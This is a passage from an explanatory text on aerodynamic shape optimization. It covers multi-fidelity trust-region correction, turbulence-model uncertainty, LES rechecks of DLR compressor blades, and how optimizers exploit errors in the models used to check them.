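Before the test, Cruz had asked aerodynamicists where the prediction would be worst, and all of them expected it to be at the highest Mach number and lowest Reynolds number. The gap there was large, 0.113, as they expected, but most of it came from the definition of maximum lift. At that condition the lift keeps rising with the angle of attack and never peaks, so Cruz took the maximum to be the point where the lift curve has no curvature. A slight change in the curve can move that point a long way. It was at 19.8 degrees in the tunnel and 14.2 in the calculation. At equal angles between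 10 and 20 degrees, the largest gap in lift was only 0.046. A search for the largest disagreement can evidently exploit a weakness in the way an engineer measures disagreement.

Cruz did not establish why the prediction failed near Mach 0.55. Uncertainty in the tunnel's turbulence is an unlikely cause, because changing the transition threshold to allow for it hardly affected the predicted maximum lift. The discrepancy may be partly due to the experiment. Cruz listed the accuracy of the wing model and the effect of the block that held the force balance as open questions, and had recorded surface pressures that might help answer them.

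The search exposed other weaknesses in the experiment. The wing shook near the stall at many conditions, which invalidated the planned error analysis. The instruments worked near the limits of their range, so at almost every condition the systematic uncertainty was at least as large as the random uncertainty.

The main limitation for shape optimization is that Cruz varied the flight condition but not the wing. Searching for the worst shape in a wind tunnel would require a new wind-tunnel model for every candidate. Searching for shapes on which two codes disagree is much easier, but it cannot find an error that both codes share. Raphael Haftka, one of Cruz's supervisors, had proposed in 1990 using optimization to sharpen differences between models.

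### Correcting a cheap code during the search

An engineer with two codes can also use the better one to correct the other as the optimization proceeds. Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, describe a systematic way to do this. Let f(x) be the drag from the expensive code and g(x) the drag from the cheap one. Starting from the current shape, x₀, each step works as follows:

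1. Run both codes at x₀ and calculate their gradients. From these, find the ratio β = f/g and its slope β′.
2. Correct the cheap code with a straight-line approximation of that ratio: a(x) = [β(x₀) + β′(x₀)(x − x₀)] g(x). At x₀, the corrected code a has the same value and slope as f.
3. Minimize a(x) without moving any variable by more than a distance Δ. The shapes within this distance form the trust region.
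4. Run the expensive code at the new shape, x₁, and divide the actual saving by the predicted one: ρ = [f(x₀) − f(x₁)] / [f(x₀) − a(x₁)].
5. Keep the new shape if the expensive code gives it less drag than the old one. Otherwise, go back to x₀.
6. Double Δ if ρ is close to 1 or larger, reduce it if ρ is very small, and otherwise leave it alone.

The third item may take many runs of the cheap code, but the whole step tries only one new shape in the expensive code.

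Let the slow code be the flawed code from the earlier one-variable example, f(x) = 100 + 50x² − 20x, and let the fast code be g(x) = 80 + 16x + 40x². At the baseline, x = 0, the slope of f is −20 counts per unit of x and the slope of g is +16, so the two codes predict lower drag in opposite directions. An optimizer using g alone would go to x = −0.2, where the slow code predicts 106 counts, 6 more than at the baseline.

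At x = 0 the ratio β is 100/80 = 1.25, and its slope is

β′ = (f′g − fg′)/g² = (−20 × 80 − 100 × 16)/80² = −0.5

The corrected code is therefore

a(x) = (1.25 − 0.5x)(80 + 16x + 40x²) = 100 − 20x + 42x² − 20x³

Its slope at x = 0 is now −20, as it should be. With Δ = 0.1, a is lowest at the edge of the trust region, x = 0.1, where it is 98.4 counts and the high-fidelity code gives 98.5. The actual reduction is 1.5 counts and the predicted reduction is 1.6, so ρ is 0.94. The optimizer keeps the new shape and doubles Δ to 0.2.

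After a new correction at x = 0.1, the next step goes to about x = 0.255, past the better model's minimum at x = 0.2. The reduction is only about half of what was predicted, so ρ falls to about 0.47. The shape is still an improvement, so the optimizer keeps it and leaves Δ unchanged. Later steps approach x = 0.2.

### A fivefold saving on two variables

Alexandrov and colleagues tested the method on an airfoil with a separate flap, at Mach 0.75 and a Reynolds number of 9 million. The slower code solved the RANS equations in about 21 minutes, while the faster one solved the Euler equations on a coarser grid in 23 seconds. With only two variables, the angle of attack and the vertical position of the flap, they could map the drag over the whole design space. The two codes had opposite trends, as in the example above, and the correction reversed the Euler code's trend.

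| | RANS code alone | Both codes |
|---|---|---|
| RANS drag calculations | 14 | 3 |
| RANS gradient calculations | 13 | 3 |
| Euler drag calculations | – | 19 |
| Euler gradient calculations | – | 9 |
| Total time | About 12 hours | About 2.4 hours |

The optimizer reached the solution in two steps and lowered the drag from 171 counts to 148. The problem had no lift requirement, so the result is more useful for judging the algorithm than for designing a flap. Earlier tests on a wing and an airfoil, using an Euler code on fine and coarse grids, gave about a threefold saving.

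How much computing time the method saves depends on how well the corrected code predicts the slower code's results away from the current shape. If the prediction is good only very near that shape, the optimizer has to run the slower code at every small step, and the method becomes an ordinary optimization. Alexandrov and colleagues had run earlier tests with more than ten variables, but they were only "cautiously optimistic" about larger problems with two kinds of physics.

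The method is also guaranteed to converge to a critical point of the expensive code's drag, provided that the drag functions vary smoothly with the shape, their derivatives are bounded, and the correction matches value and slope at the start of every step. A critical point is a shape where the gradient is zero or where the limits on the variables block further descent. It is usually a local minimum, so a better shape may exist elsewhere. A false minimum created by the expensive code's grid also counts as a critical point, so the user still has to control grid error.

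The proof doesn't require either code to be accurate. Errors in the high-fidelity code change where the search ends, whereas those in the low-fidelity code only slow it. In the one-variable example, the optimizer converges as guaranteed, but to x = 0.2, where the true drag is 2 counts higher than at the baseline.

### Errors that RANS codes share

The code used for the check is often a RANS code, which solves flow equations averaged over time. Averaging leaves extra terms, called Reynolds stresses, which describe how turbulent fluctuations carry momentum. The averaged equations do not determine these stresses, so a turbulence model has to supply them. The models engineers use most assume that the stresses are proportional to the rate at which the average flow deforms. This assumption works poorly where the flow separates or curves strongly, so two RANS codes that both make it can agree with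 each other and still be wrong.

*Optimization under turbulence model uncertainty for aerospace design* (Cook, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a turbulence model's error can vary with the shape. One popular model predicts that the NACA 0012 will stall at an angle of attack of about 12 degrees, while the experiment suggests 18. On the more curved NACA 4412, the same model errs the other way, predicting too little stall. An optimizer that moves from one kind of shape towards the other could find an apparent improvement that comes from this change in error.

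They estimated the uncertainty by pushing the Reynolds stresses to the limits of what is physically possible. The fluctuations can act along one direction, in two directions or equally in all three, and their alignment can feed the turbulence as much or as little as possible. That would give six combinations, but alignment makes no difference when the fluctuations are equal in all directions, so five remain. The optimizer runs the flow code once for each and minimizes the worst result:

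J(x) = max{f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x), f₄(x), f₅(x)}

The five runs give a range of possible results, but not how likely each one is. The range may be too wide in places, because the method disturbs the stresses throughout the flow, even where the turbulence model is accurate.

Cook and colleagues redesigned the NACA 0012 to maximize its lift-to-drag ratio at a 14-degree angle of attack, Mach 0.15 and a Reynolds number of 6 million. They used eight shape variables and required a box half a chord long and 8% of the chord deep to fit inside the airfoil. The airfoil from the ordinary optimization begins to stall at 10 degrees in one of the five runs, while the one from the worst-case optimization does not begin to stall before 14 degrees in any of them.

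This is encouraging, but Cook and colleagues used the same five runs to design the second airfoil and to judge it. If the optimizer worked, that airfoil had to have the better worst case at 14 degrees, just as the airfoils optimized with XFOIL had to do better in XFOIL. The comparison at other angles is fairer, though it still uses the same uncertainty estimate. The second airfoil also has a pronounced bump on its upper surface, which fills some of the space where separated flow would otherwise be. Drela's point-tuned airfoils had bumps for a similar reason, and this optimization also sampled only one angle of attack. Cook and colleagues did not test either airfoil in a wind tunnel.

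Their other example was a diffuser, a widening duct that slows the air and raises its pressure. The ordinary optimum depended on the turbulence model, because the best shapes bring the flow close to separation and the models differ in when they predict separation. The worst-case design kept the flow attached in all five runs. Engineers could also treat a large spread between the runs as a warning and exclude those shapes, much like using a confidence limit on a neural network.

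### Rechecking compressor blades with large-eddy simulation

Large-eddy simulation relies much less on a turbulence model than RANS does, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, according to *Examining the Potential of High-Order Scale-Resolving Simulation* (Goinis, Satcunanathan and Bergmann, 2025). Goinis and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, used the method to recheck optimized blade sections from a small jet engine.

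The blades are guide vanes, which turn the air to leave almost parallel to the engine's axis. The inflow has a Mach number of 0.6 and a Reynolds number of 150,000, low enough for separation bubbles to matter. The optimizer adjusted 22 design variables to get low losses at the design angle and at angles 5 degrees above and below it. At the design angle, the outflow had to be between −0.2 and 1.4 degrees from the axis, and the limits were wider at the other two angles. The RANS code included a transition model.

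The group then simulated four of the optimized blades. The RANS code had overestimated their losses at the design angle by roughly 13 to 17% and underestimated how far they turn the air, by more than 2 degrees in some cases. All four blades had met the limits on outflow angle in the RANS calculation but broke them in the new simulations.

An error that is the same for every shape is harmless in an objective, but in a constraint it moves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable shapes. Optimizers tend to push designs up to such boundaries.

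The error in the outflow angle was fairly constant from blade to blade, so it was easy to correct. Goinis and colleagues lowered the limits by the average error at each condition, which was 1.4 degrees at the design angle, 0.8 at the higher angle and 2.2 at the lower one. They reran the RANS optimization, chose a new blade with nearly the same losses as one of the first four, and simulated it. The new blade met the limits at two conditions and missed by about 0.2 degrees at the third. This was a fair test because they had calculated the correction without using the new blade, although its shape was similar to those of the earlier blades.

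This correction matches only the better model's value, whereas Alexandrov and colleagues' method also matches its slope. The correction would not work if the error changed quickly with the shape, and Goinis and colleagues do not expect such a simple correction to work for a complete three-dimensional compressor stage. Their comparison was slightly uneven because the inflow Mach number in the simulations differed from the RANS value by up to 6%, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the RANS calculations at matching Mach numbers.

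An optimizer can also combine both kinds of calculation in one surrogate. Matar, Cinnella and Gloerfelt (2025), in *Cost-effective multi-fidelity strategy for the optimization of high-Reynolds number turbine flows*, optimized a supersonic turbine vane this way, using many RANS calculations and fewer than ten large-eddy simulations. Each large-eddy simulation had 440 million grid points, compared with 142,500 for a RANS calculation. The RANS code predicted the broad trends well, but it agreed less closely with the large-eddy simulations near the best designs, and optimizing with RANS alone gave a poorer vane.

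Alternatively, engineers can improve the RANS model. Zhang (2020), in *Customized data-driven RANS closures for bi-fidelity LES-RANS optimization*, fitted a turbulence model to one large-eddy simulation (LES), which greatly improved the agreement between RANS and LES for other shapes as well. The optimizer then needed only two LES runs to find the best shape as judged by LES. The test case was a standard flow over a row of hills, and a wing may be harder.

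### When the check becomes the target

If engineers use the better model only once, at the end, it doesn't influence which shape wins, so its estimate of the winner's drag is free of the optimizer's curse, though it still includes the model's own errors. The disadvantage is that if this late check rejects the design, the engineers still don't have a good one. Lockheed's engineers were in this position after the wind-tunnel test of their redesigned C-141 airfoil.

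Checking shapes with the better model throughout the search can lead to better designs, but the optimizer can then exploit that model's errors too, because the model helps determine which shape wins. This is unavoidable in the two-code method, which accepts a shape only if it lowers the drag computed by the RANS code. The final design is as well adapted to the RANS code's errors as if the optimizer had used only that code.

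The same would happen with large-eddy simulation. Luo, Zhang and He (2025) already use it directly inside an optimizer in *Shape optimization for trailing-edge noise reduction using large-eddy simulation and ensemble-based method*, estimating the gradient from the spread of a group of sample designs. Ordinary adjoint methods work poorly here because the eddies are chaotic.

*The prospect of using LES and DES in engineering design* (2014) points out that averages from large-eddy simulation also contain random sampling error unless the simulation runs for an infinite time. This error usually shrinks with the square root of the running time, so halving it takes four times as long. *Parallel optimization for large eddy simulations* (2014) deals with the noise by fitting a statistical model to the results. An optimizer that instead picks the lowest result is again subject to the optimizer's curse.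 Repeating the winner's simulation with a fresh sample would remove the false gain, but not any error in the physics, which would be the same in both runs.

Even a final check can become part of the search if engineers keep redesigning until something passes. If each bad design has a 5% chance of passing because of an error in the check, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad designs passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

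It therefore makes sense to keep one test that the designers do not use for tuning. Once the DLR group used its four simulations to shift the limits, they became part of the design process, and the simulation of the new blade served as the independent check. Finding any error in the large-eddy simulations themselves would require another kind of test. DLR has already tested the original blade extensively in its cascade wind tunnel in Cologne and could test the new one there too.
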